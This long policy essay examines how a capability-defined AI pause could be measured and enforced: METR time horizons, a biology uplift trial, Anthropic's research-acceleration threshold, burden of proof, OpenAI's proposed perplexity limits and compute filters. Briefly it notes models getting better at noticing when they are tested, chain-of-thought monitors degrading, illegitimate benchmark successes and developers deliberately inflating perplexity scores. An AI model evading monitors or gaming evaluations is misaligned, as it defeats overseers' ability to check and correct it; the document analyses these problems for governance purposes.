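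Successes therefore need checking too. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, a summary of METR's published results, reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR also corrected its figure for Claude Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Under a 13-hour limit, that correction alone would have brought the developer into compliance.

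A regulator can settle the choice between 50% and 80% success by writing it into the rule. The statistical uncertainty is harder to reduce. The top of the range for Claude Mythos Preview is about 6.5 times the bottom, or around 11 months of progress at one doubling every four months. That is as long as the safety margin in the earlier example. Repeating the same tasks would not narrow the range much. METR would need many more tasks that take people days or weeks, which are expensive to build and to time.

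### A biology trial that could not settle the matter

Human trials give more direct evidence about harm than any benchmark can, but they are slow and their results can be very imprecise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks related to producing a virus. Some could use language models, while the rest had only the internet.

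The main outcome was completing the series, which 5.2% of the people with language models did, compared with 6.6% of those without. With about 76 people in each group, that is four people compared with five. The researchers also pooled the results of the separate tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Suppose the line were a twofold rise in a novice's chance of success, the ratio that Anterola and colleagues give as an example for biology. The trial's interval includes models that make novices worse, make no difference, or are well over the line. The trial is some evidence that models of that generation did not make novices as capable as virologists, but an inspector could not have used it to tell which side of the line those models were on.

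A larger trial would help, but it would need many more participants. The following estimates assume the 6.6% success rate without a model, 95% confidence, and an 80% chance that the trial reaches a clear answer. If a model gives no help, showing that it raises success on the main outcome less than twofold takes about 730 novices. If it raises success 1.4-fold, the trial needs about 2,300, because the true effect is closer to the twofold line. Scoring partial progress would reduce these numbers, but it would measure something further from the harm.

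The trial took place in the summer of 2025, and developers had released stronger models by the time the results came out in early 2026. No comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have followed. If a pause had to wait for this sort of evidence, it would always be based on tests of models several months out of date.

Trials can also get harder to run as models become more useful. To measure how much AI speeds up experienced programmers, METR has randomly allowed or forbidden it on each task. In a follow-up, METR (2026) found that some programmers declined to take part or withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help most, so its estimate of the speedup was probably too low. The follow-up also paid $50 an hour instead of $150, which may have discouraged people from taking part. In a progress report the same month, METR (2026) called the method "now unreliable". A biology trial could avoid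 some of these problems by recruiting novices and controlling what they use, but it would still need people willing to work without a model.

### Did Anthropic's progress double?

Anthropic's threshold for AI research, a doubling of its normal rate of progress, is the best recent example of competent people measuring nearly the same thing and reaching different verdicts. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that it had found no sustained doubling. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times at that point, in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5.

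About six weeks later METR published its own study, after working with Anthropic's internal data. It concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Most newspapers carried the version in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*. The "nearly" comes from a narrower calculation using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that growth on that index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

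The two findings differ partly because they cover different models. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.7 times in its technical report on Claude Haiku 5.5, and METR said its own figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not yet released. Anthropic had finished training three such models between July and October. An outsider working only from public models would have underestimated the acceleration.

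Most of the remaining difference is uncertainty. Anthropic's estimates of 1.5 and 1.7 both lie within METR's interval, so the studies do not contradict each other statistically. The threshold of 2 is also within that interval, in the middle of the range that both studies allow. METR's broader judgement was that a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within its team.

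The estimate also depends on the analysts' choices. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a blog summary, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's alternative analyses, and 1.4 when METR included models from every developer. The comparison period matters too. METR warned that growth between 2023 and 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. But METR's comparison period starts just before the industry-wide acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, so comparing 2026 with 2022 and 2023 would probably give a much larger ratio than 1.9.

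Which index to use is another choice. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd says he could not get a clear explanation of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and multi-step computer tasks, while mathematics accounts for more of Epoch's at the top end. Both use tasks that are easy to check, and METR thinks its index may overstate the real improvement for that reason.

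METR guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone would have raised the rate to about 1.7 times its old level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9), which would not trigger a rule that required AI to have caused the whole doubling. Anthropic's rule requires only that AI is a plausible explanation for the doubling, and METR's figures meet that requirement or very nearly do.

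Several larger numbers describe people's output rather than how fast models improve. Staff using Anthropic's best internal model guessed in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Contributors at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From that, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, inferred that coding tools alone had more than doubled a researcher's output, though some of his colleagues disagree. In a survey of people who use AI at work, METR (2026) found that the typical respondent claimed to work three times as fast but to produce only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff, who know that people judge this badly, gave the lowest estimates. Even if a company's staff write code twice as fast, its models may not improve twice as fast, because experiments still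 take time and chips.

Within days, Anthropic changed its assessment of whether it had met the threshold. Its filing for a stock market listing had said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had. On 9 November, it had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based the amendment on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress.

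Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that both statements can be true because the policy covers progress that Anthropic either observes or expects. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study, and she concluded from the published version that the company had already crossed the threshold. This is awkward for a pause because the company was over the line but none of its released models was, so an inspector would have had no particular model to forbid.

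The determination did not stop Anthropic's work either. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to build its successors, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). He described the delay as a voluntary step to improve safeguards.

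### Who has to prove it

When the evidence doesn't settle which side of the line a model is on, the verdict depends on who has the burden of proof. If the rule requires the inspector to show that the model has a forbidden ability, the model is legal until someone does so. If it requires the developer to show that the model lacks the ability, doubt counts against the model. The table applies both versions to the cases above, treating Anthropic's rate of progress as if it were a property of a model.

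| Case | Line | Evidence | Inspector must show presence | Developer must show absence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heron's checkpoint, first test | 10% of grid attacks | At most 26% | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 40-hour tasks | 8.5 to 55 hours | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Mid-2025 language models | Twofold help to novices | 0.74 to 2.62 | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Anthropic's progress | Twice the earlier rate | 1.5 to 2.8 | Permitted | Forbidden |
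| Finished Heron, six successes in ten | 10% of grid attacks | At least 30% | Forbidden | Forbidden |

In every case but the last, the outcome depends entirely on who bears the burden of proof, so that question deserves at least as much attention in a treaty as the level of the line.

The main argument for putting the burden of proof on the developer is that the developer holds the evidence. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on private internal tests, which outsiders can't use to check whether a model has crossed a threshold. Gaps in the record therefore help the company if the inspector has to prove that a model has a dangerous capability.

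METR's reviews of Anthropic show that this can happen even when a company cooperates. Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automated research drew on a survey of its staff. In May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion because, among other problems, the survey's sample was small and its questions were too coarse. METR (2026) also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one, a small mistake that treated missing evidence as evidence of absence.

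Anthropic's August report raised a similar doubt. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A finding of "plausible" would be enough to stop a developer that had to prove its models were below the threshold, but far too weak for an inspector who had to prove they were above it.

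Secrecy also makes it harder to show that a model is below the line. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible readings. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would give competitors a road map. That is a fair reason to withhold the evidence from the public but not from a regulator, and a developer who had to prove that a capability was absent would want the regulator to see it.

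A developer would normally make its argument in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues describe three kinds of argument used in safety cases. A developer can argue that the model is unable to do the harmful thing, that controls would prevent the harm even if it could, or that the model is unlikely to attempt it. Under a capability-defined pause, only the first argument counts, because the rule forbids the ability itself, however well the company guards the model. Developers would therefore lose the other two arguments, which they will increasingly want to use as their models gain dangerous abilities.

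The objection to this burden is that no test can prove with certainty that a model is below the line, so a regulator who demanded certainty would forbid everything. The rule would therefore have to state how much confidence is enough and how much elicitation the developer must do. If the line were a 10% success rate and the rule required 95% confidence, a developer could pass by making 100 properly elicited attempts and recording no more than four successes. A model with a true success rate of 1% would almost always pass, but one with a true rate of 5%, which is also below the line, would fail more than half the time.

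More attempts would show that many of the models in that position are below the line, if the developer decided they were worth the money. A company that trains frontier models can afford a hundred attempts at a network attack, but not a trial with 2,300 novices for each new model. In biology, a developer with this burden of proof would in practice have to stop training while its models still failed at the simplest steps needed for any dangerous project, because only then would cheap tests be convincing.

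## Could skill at predicting text serve as the line?

Tests of dangerous abilities need a well-trained model, good tools and a lot of effort, and a model's failure on them proves little. How well a model predicts unseen text is much easier to measure. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should compare their models by this skill and agree on scores that nobody may exceed until people are better at monitoring AI. This is probably the closest a leading company has come to proposing an industry-wide pause defined by capability.

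### How the score works

Before each token of a test text, a model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Evaluators look up the probability it gave to the token that did come next, take the natural logarithm, and average the results over the text:

log-perplexity = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

N is the number of tokens, p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first token before seeing it, and so on. The whole expression is what earlier sections called prediction loss, and perplexity is e raised to that power.

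If a model gives the four tokens in a line of code probabilities of 90%, 60%, 50% and 25%, the negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.51, 0.69 and 1.39, and the model's score is their average, 0.67. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 100% would score zero. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, stresses that the score measures prediction and not success at tasks, but finds it fascinating how well it still tracks performance in practice.

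A developer can calculate log-perplexity for any pretraining checkpoint without fine-tuning it first, because pretraining trains the model to predict text. A test of weapons knowledge would need a fine-tuned copy of each checkpoint. Log-perplexity is also far more precise, since a text of a million tokens provides a million measurements, while a test of grid attacks may provide ten.

The score is also unusually easy to forecast, as OpenAI's prediction for GPT-4 showed. A company scaling up a familiar recipe could therefore estimate in advance whether a planned run would break a limit on log-perplexity, which removes much of the advantage of a limit on FLOP.

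### Pachocki's case

Pachocki describes AI development as building a large computer, using it to pretrain a model, and then drawing out the model's abilities with prompts, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. He thinks pretraining creates the surprising abilities and the later work mostly elicits them, so progress in prediction is the best guide to what is coming. He calls the pretrained model a compressor because prediction and compression are mathematically equivalent. A program can store a token in about −log₂ p bits if the model gave it probability p, so better predictions produce smaller files. At a log-perplexity of 0.99 the text takes about 1.43 bits per token, and at 0.76 about 1.10.

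OpenAI published its scores with the proposal, though such figures are normally closely guarded. The test text was a fixed snapshot of the company's code that it had kept out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The middle column below converts each score into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the correct token.

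| Log-perplexity | Probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.80 | Over 45% | "Transformative" abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing open questions in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Further transformative abilities, of unknown kinds |

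The mathematical results seem to have impressed Pachocki most. OpenAI had been giving its models unsolved problems for more than a year. Once it upgraded to a model at about 0.76, solutions arrived one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki, who had worked in the field, found this surreal. He thinks the same could happen in deep learning research, with a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI's scores had already improved much faster in 2026, which the company attributed mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

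The window from 0.68 to 0.70 may not be far off, since the distance from 0.76 to 0.68 is the same as from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. Pachocki also expects oversight to get worse along the way. Developers now rely heavily on chain-of-thought monitors, programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. He expects such methods to degrade further and models to get better at noticing when someone is testing or training them.

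He therefore wants "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" that developers promise not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. They could then agree on the next limit. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, backed the idea the same day and called the post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while, as Reuters' *OpenAI backs common AI development limits with ‘perplexity’ as key safety metric* reported.

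Pachocki did not name a first limit. He also stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which scores. He expects surprises at 0.70 but gives no evidence that 0.71 is safe or that 0.69 is dangerous. His criterion for lifting the limit is just as loose. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) points out that the proposal does not settle how to measure the milestone or who would verify it.

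### Tokens of different sizes

The score is an average per token, but companies use different tokenisers, the software that cuts text into tokens. A tokeniser that makes smaller tokens produces more of them from the same text, and each is usually easier to guess, so two models' scores on the same file may not be directly comparable.

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tokens in the file | 250 | 320 |
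| Log-perplexity per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total for the file | 200 | 208 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.300 |
| Result under a limit of 0.70 per token | Permitted | Forbidden |

Model B has the lower score per token but predicts the file worse, as the totals show. The limit would forbid the weaker model and permit the stronger one. Model B would need a score of 0.625 per token to match Model A.

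David Manheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, writes that Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a naive comparison would make Anthropic's models look much closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees, including the researcher Boaz Barak, quickly replied that they were not making a specific proposal and that the adjustment was not hard. They are right that the adjustment is easy, because dividing the total by the length of the file in bytes removes the distortion. Manheim also complains that a company seeking a common rule in good faith should not leave its rivals to explain why the rule needs correcting.

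Microsoft soon showed that companies can compare scores when they cooperate. Its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, announced that Microsoft's base model MAI-2 scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. The two scores are directly comparable because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokeniser. According to thezvi, Suleyman called this a special case and suggested that companies with other tokenisers might have to report bits per byte.

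The choice of text is harder to fix. A test made of OpenAI's code favours a company that puts more code in its training data, whether or not its model is better at anything else, and Raschka mentions the share of code as something developers still adjust. The test may also favour OpenAI, whose models could have learned its habits from the rest of its code. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (AI Futures Project, 2026) write that a reasonable third party could fairly easily assemble a shared test set. The set would have to include much more than code, and the third party would have to keep it secret, since a model that had trained on the text would predict it extremely well.

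Even OpenAI's measurements may not be fully consistent over time. thezvi notes that the company changed tokenisers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and may not have corrected for it. He also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studies AI scaling, suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve results from how it was measured. thezvi doubts this, but OpenAI concedes that it had only a small amount of held-out data. Having so little data is a weakness if a limit depends on a few hundredths of a point, though a larger test set would fix this.

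### Progress that doesn't change the score

Log-perplexity barely reflects post-training, which can multiply a model's capabilities. In thezvi's reading of OpenAI's chart, the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 scored about the same, although OpenAI released the two models almost three years apart. He concludes that OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to models that reason at length, with the exception of GPT-4.5, which was larger. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go meaningfully below GPT-4's score, the agreement would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

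Under a limit of 0.70, the hypothetical Heron could finish pretraining at 0.73 and then learn to attack power grids in post-training without its developer breaking any rule.

Pachocki lists this weakness himself, noting that step-by-step reasoning greatly increases a model's abilities without lowering its score. He could reply that post-training only elicits what pretraining has already put into the model, so a limit on pretraining still limits the final system. If so, the limit is loose, because OpenAI took years to draw out the abilities latent in a model with GPT-4's score. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher. Such a system could most likely help build even smarter AIs while everyone obeyed the limit. To prevent that, developers would need a second limit, this one on post-training,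 comparable to the separate ceiling in MIRI's proposed agreement.

Manheim reached much the same conclusion in a discussion under his post, where he called any limit on pretraining alone "fundamentally insufficient". Given the uncertainty and the size of the risk, he would first stop all training until everyone agrees on rules.

### Loss and danger

Pachocki concedes that the score does not correspond to any task people care about. Its value as a warning depends on whether skill at prediction tracks general ability, and there is decent evidence that it does. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) plotted language models' average benchmark scores against the number of bits they needed per character of text, and the points fell close to a straight line. Measuring per character also avoids the tokeniser problem. But a straight line can't hold over a very wide range, because benchmark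 scores stop at 100%. Experiments have also given conflicting results on whether models with equal losses have equal abilities.

OpenAI's table is weaker evidence than it looks. Everything about OpenAI's models was improving between GPT-3.5 and the model at 0.76, including their post-training and how long they could think. thezvi accepts that the new mathematical ability arrived when Pachocki says it did, but points out that the lower loss may not have caused it. OpenAI also matched abilities to scores after it had seen the abilities.

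An average over all kinds of text is almost no help in judging a particular danger. Suppose one token in 10,000 of a broad test set concerns dangerous pathogens, and a new model raises the probability of those tokens from 10% to 60%. This huge gain in knowledge lowers the log-perplexity of the whole set by only 0.00018. The score on a test made of one company's code might not change at all. Like the Epoch Capabilities Index, log-perplexity would therefore rank the harmless Plover as more dangerous than Heron.

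Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, raise a more technical problem. They work at Google DeepMind, and they show that the score mixes how often a model is right with how confident it is. In their simplest case, a model always chooses between two answers with the same confidence. If it is right a fraction a of the time and gives its chosen answer the probability 1 − γ, then

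log-perplexity = −a ln(1 − γ) − (1 − a) ln γ

A model that is right 80% of the time with 80% confidence scores 0.50. One that is right 85% of the time with 99% confidence gets a worse score, 0.70, because the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A rule forbidding models that score below 0.60 would therefore permit the more accurate model and forbid the less accurate one.

The same researchers prove that a low score can hide complete failure on some inputs. They study models that copy strings of zeros and ones. If a model of the usual design copies one long string with near certainty, there must be another string that it copies wrongly with a log-perplexity close to zero. For example, given a string of zeros ending in a single one, the model may get only the last digit wrong, and the effect of that error on the average shrinks as the string gets longer. They saw this pattern in a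 small model they trained and, with more noise, in Google's Gemma 3. These cases are artificial, and frontier models compared on a large, varied text are unlikely to differ this much in confidence. But these cases show why a small difference in scores is weak evidence about which model is more capable.

### The unknown floor

No model can reach a log-perplexity of zero on real text, because some of what people write is unpredictable. Nobody knows the lowest score a model could reach. Pachocki expects progress on the score to look slower as models approach that minimum, with each small gain corresponding to a larger increase in intelligence.

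The same drop in loss could be a moderate advance or an enormous one, depending on the floor. In the scaling curve that OpenAI used for GPT-4, the loss above the floor shrinks as a power of compute. Suppose the exponent is −0.1, which is an assumption, and a company wants to reduce its loss from 0.76 to 0.70. If the floor is 0.50, the loss above it must fall from 0.26 to 0.20, which takes about 14 times as much compute. If the floor is 0.60, the loss above it must fall from 0.16 to 0.10, which takes about 110 times as much.

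This makes it hard to space successive limits sensibly. If developers agreed to lower the limit by 0.05 at a time, each step might allow a much larger jump in ability than the one before. Raschka would like OpenAI's chart redrawn with training compute instead of dates. That would help outsiders estimate the floor and see how much of the recent improvement came from better methods.

Larsen and colleagues aren't very worried about the floor or the weak link to particular tasks. Both problems make it hard to choose the score at which a slowdown should begin, but Larsen and colleagues think it should begin now, because safety research, security and society's readiness all lag behind. The simple version of the proposal they assess forbids training any model with a lower log-perplexity than today's best for at least the next few months. MIRI chose its FLOP limit in much the same way. Caution is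 a reasonable basis for a first limit, but it doesn't help anyone decide when to lift that limit.

### Scoring badly on purpose

Companies normally want their models' log-perplexity as low as possible, but under a limit, a company that wanted to keep training would want the official figure to be higher than its model's real skill would suggest. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Manheim's post, thinks it is surely easy to raise a model's perplexity while hardly hurting the abilities the company cares about.

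Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example that a developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. The model would give every token containing a Z zero probability, and since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text would make its log-perplexity infinite. Anyone would notice that trick, but subtler versions probably exist.

An auditor could look for them by reading the company's training code and data, and by briefly training a copy of the model to recover any suppressed skill. The training step is elicitation again, but it is easier here because the auditor only has to recover skill at prediction, not the ability to carry out an attack. Cases are harder when nobody can tell whether the company cheated. For example, a company might have good scientific reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, or to fill in gaps,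 and the model would then do worse on a test of predicting the next token.

Manheim thinks a base model's log-perplexity is harder to game than most other plausible measures, although he agrees that sabotaging the score on a known text would be simple. Larsen and colleagues also consider it less open to abuse than a rule that relies on each company to argue that its own model is safe. They expect auditors to notice the worst cheating and the rule to improve over time. That seems right if auditors can inspect the training data and code. Otherwise, the score would depend on the company's good faith.

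### Progress stored up under a limit

A stronger objection applies to every limit on what a model can do, however accurate the measurement. While a company stays below the limit, its researchers can keep inventing better training methods and testing them on small models, which remain legal, so unused methods accumulate. For this reason, Stein-Perlman calls restricting the creation of overly capable models a "fundamentally bad way to do pacing." He adds that the slowdown would probably end suddenly if a rival country stole the accumulated methods. He would rather cap the compute that companies use for AI research, or make them wait before using new models.

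In Anthropic's example, effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, if developers obeyed a limit for 18 months while their methods improved and their chips accumulated at the usual pace, each could then start a run with 27 times the effective compute of its last one. Forecasts and safety margins designed for normal growth would no longer be adequate. If companies returned to their old trend within three months of the end of a year-long pause, they would fit 15 months of progress into three, five times the normal speed. An ability that usually doubles every four months would double about every 24 days, and in a three-month gap between clear test results it would grow 13-fold instead of 1.7-fold.

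The stored methods would also make cheating easier during the pause. If the breakout time were two years at the start, it could be much shorter after a year of research, even if no company had trained a stronger model.

Anthropic's delay in pretraining its next model is an example of this, because smaller research projects have continued. Amodei acknowledges that these projects will make up for some of the lost time, but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

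Larsen and colleagues agree that this is a serious drawback, and they would support Pachocki's proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining algorithms. They support it anyway, partly because almost every way of slowing AI lets companies store up something that could speed progress later. Companies required to use their chips to serve customers could later move those chips back to research, and companies required to wait before using new models would build up strong, unused ones. Larsen and colleagues also argue that stored progress makes a pause worse than no pause only if the harm from the later burst outweighs the benefit of the time gained beforehand. The burst may never come if the limits last or regulators relax them gradually.

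A limit on pretraining would let companies keep improving their post-training. This weakens the rule, but it also means the rule would hold back somewhat less progress than a limit on all capabilities, so ending it would be less abrupt. Larsen and colleagues say that leaving out post-training makes the proposal incomplete, but that the proposal would be harmful only if people treated it as a substitute for better measures. They think getting any real standard adopted is worth that risk, because developers could add further limits later.

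They are probably right that a year's delay is worth having even if companies later make up most of the ground, as long as people use the year to build the monitoring that Pachocki wants. The argument for delay is weaker if nobody can tell when to resume. Stein-Perlman thinks nobody knows how to get strong evidence that resuming is safe, or is likely to find out soon. A commercial developer under pressure to resume would be tempted to accept a weak milestone, and Pachocki's post does not name anyone who would judge whether developers had reached it. Larsen and colleagues make their support conditional on a reasonable third party making that judgment.

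### Other developers' answers

By early December 2026, Microsoft appeared to be the only other large developer to have published a comparable score. Suleyman said that Microsoft fully supported OpenAI's "transparency initiative" and promised to report the company's pretraining progress on a common test, but he did not promise to stop at any particular score. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural measure for setting limits and hoped that other companies would publish their scores. thezvi called on Anthropic and Google to do so.

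Anthropic may have legal reasons for its silence. It listed its shares on 19 November, and thezvi explains that securities law restricts what it can publish until 14 December. Publishing a new measure of progress that was missing from its listing documents could also expose it to lawsuits. Thezvi adds that Anthropic has said it prefers tests of capability but has not named a specific one that companies could share.

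On 30 November, Amodei proposed requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, with a regulator able to extend the wait, according to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026). Anthropic's own trial lasts 14 days. Amodei's rule would restrict the use of a model rather than its creation, so regulators would not have to forecast what a training run will produce. They would still need a way to decide which models are significantly more capable, and Anthropic could use log-perplexity as part of that decision without accepting Pachocki's limits.

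Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, responded within hours with two principles for the whole industry. According to UA.News, they proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become. OpenAI still had not named a log-perplexity at which it would stop.

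## Who must test which models, and when?

A capability-defined pause applies to every model anyone trains, whether at a frontier company or as a student project, and nobody can test them all. One public ranking of open models listed more than 4,500. Testing each one with a hundred attempts at a single network attack, at 100 million tokens per attempt, would take about 46 trillion tokens and cover only one danger. Nearly all of those tokens would be used on models that could not get past the first few steps of the attack. A regulator therefore has to choose which models to test, who tests them and when, and decide in advance who is responsible if a model turns out to exceed the capability threshold.

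### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute is currently the best initial filter for deciding which models to test. A developer can estimate it before a run starts, and a cloud provider can confirm it without learning the developer's methods. A compute threshold is fairly hard to evade, because using less compute generally produces a weaker model. It also spares small developers, who can't afford large runs. In their scheme, crossing the threshold triggers notification and testing, and the test results help to decide what happens next. A harmless model caught by the filter therefore only has to go through some testing, whereas under an input limit the developer would lose the model.

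The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Heron, at 7 × 10^25 FLOP, would have exceeded the first threshold but not the second.

Even the European filter would go out of date quickly. Peter Barnett of MIRI, in *The Closing Window* (2026), cites estimates that the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a developer could train Heron's equal with less than 10^25 FLOP after about 21 months, and at the fastest rate in under six months. To keep catching such models for two years, a regulator would have to start with a filter at about 8 × 10^24 FLOP for the slowest rate or 2 × 10^22 for the fastest. Sixteen H100 chips could do a run of 2 × 10^22 FLOP in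 about two weeks, so a regulator who planned for the fastest rate would have a great many runs to check.

A filter on compute also misses models whose danger doesn't come from one large training run. Barnett points to training spread over many small clusters and to letting a finished model think for longer. A small model built for one purpose, such as designing proteins, could be dangerous even though no regulator would think to check a model of that size.

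Post-training is the largest gap. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, partly because the known scaling laws describe pretraining and partly because developers and their customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly. They say fine-tuning usually takes about 1% of pretraining compute, and 14% in the largest case they knew of. The AI Act's preamble also counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. Including post-training would have raised Heron's total only from 6 × 10^25 to 7 × 10^25 FLOP. The regulator needs a separate trigger for further training, even when it uses little compute compared with the original run.

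A second inexpensive filter could follow the first, so that only models that did well on log-perplexity, or on a short set of automated tests, would go on to full elicitation. Log-perplexity would suit this job better than it suits a ban, since a misleading score would lead to some unnecessary testing or, at worst, one missed check among several.

### Five ways to reach the line

Developers can produce a forbidden model in several ways, and the filter works properly for only one of them. No law yet assigns the duties as the table does, but this division would be workable.

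| Route | Who tests, and when | Who answers for a breach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New pretraining run | The developer, at set checkpoints; an outside evaluator, near the line and after post-training | The developer |
| Reinforcement learning on an old model | The same two, every few days once further training passes 1% of the original compute | Whoever runs the further training |
| A customer's fine-tune | The original developer, if the tuning happens on its servers; the customer, if it holds the weights | The original developer for anything cheap tuning brings out, the customer for the rest |
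| Training on another model's outputs | The new model's developer, as if it had also used the first model's compute | The new model's developer |
| An open-weight model that others improve | An outside evaluator, before release; a government institute, every few months afterwards | The publisher for improvements it should have tested, the improver for the rest |

A new pretraining run is the easiest case, because the developer knows its size in advance and saves checkpoints anyway. Some outside assessors already get access to unfinished models. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025) that assessors had received early checkpoints of o3 as well as the final launch candidates, and it says it has supported tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4. But companies schedule these tests around a release. METR argued in January 2025 that testing before release is not an adequate way to manage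 risk, since a model can be dangerous while it is still inside the company. Under a pause, testing would have to follow the training run, whether or not the developer planned a release.

The trigger has to be low when an old model is trained further with reinforcement learning. Heron's post-training used about 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, so it would have passed 1% of the pretraining compute within the first day. MIRI's draft treaty is much stricter, capping further training of models that predate it at 10^23 FLOP, which Heron's developer would have used up in under four hours.

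It is harder to decide who must test a model that a customer has fine-tuned. Under guidelines that the European Commission published in 2025, a company that modifies another company's general-purpose model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For Heron, a third would be 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice what its own dangerous post-training used. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning for powerful additions typically took less than 1% of the original compute, so most dangerous fine-tunes would leave the customer with no duty. It seems fairer and more practical to hold the original developer responsible for whatever fine-tuning can bring out with little compute. The developer decides who gets access and can test the model before giving it to anyone. A customer that lies about its purpose, or uses far more compute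 than the developer could reasonably have tried, should be responsible for the result.

A compute filter can miss a model trained on another model's outputs. Suppose a small model, Finch, is trained with 2 × 10^24 FLOP on millions of Heron's answers about control systems. Finch is well under the European threshold but may have inherited much of Heron's skill. If the regulator adds Heron's compute to Finch's, the total is 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP and Finch must be tested. To do this, the regulator would need to know where the training data came from, and only Finch's developer can tell it. Heron's developer might notice somebody collecting answers in bulk and could have a duty to report it, but it would be harsh to blame that developer for a copy it never agreed to.

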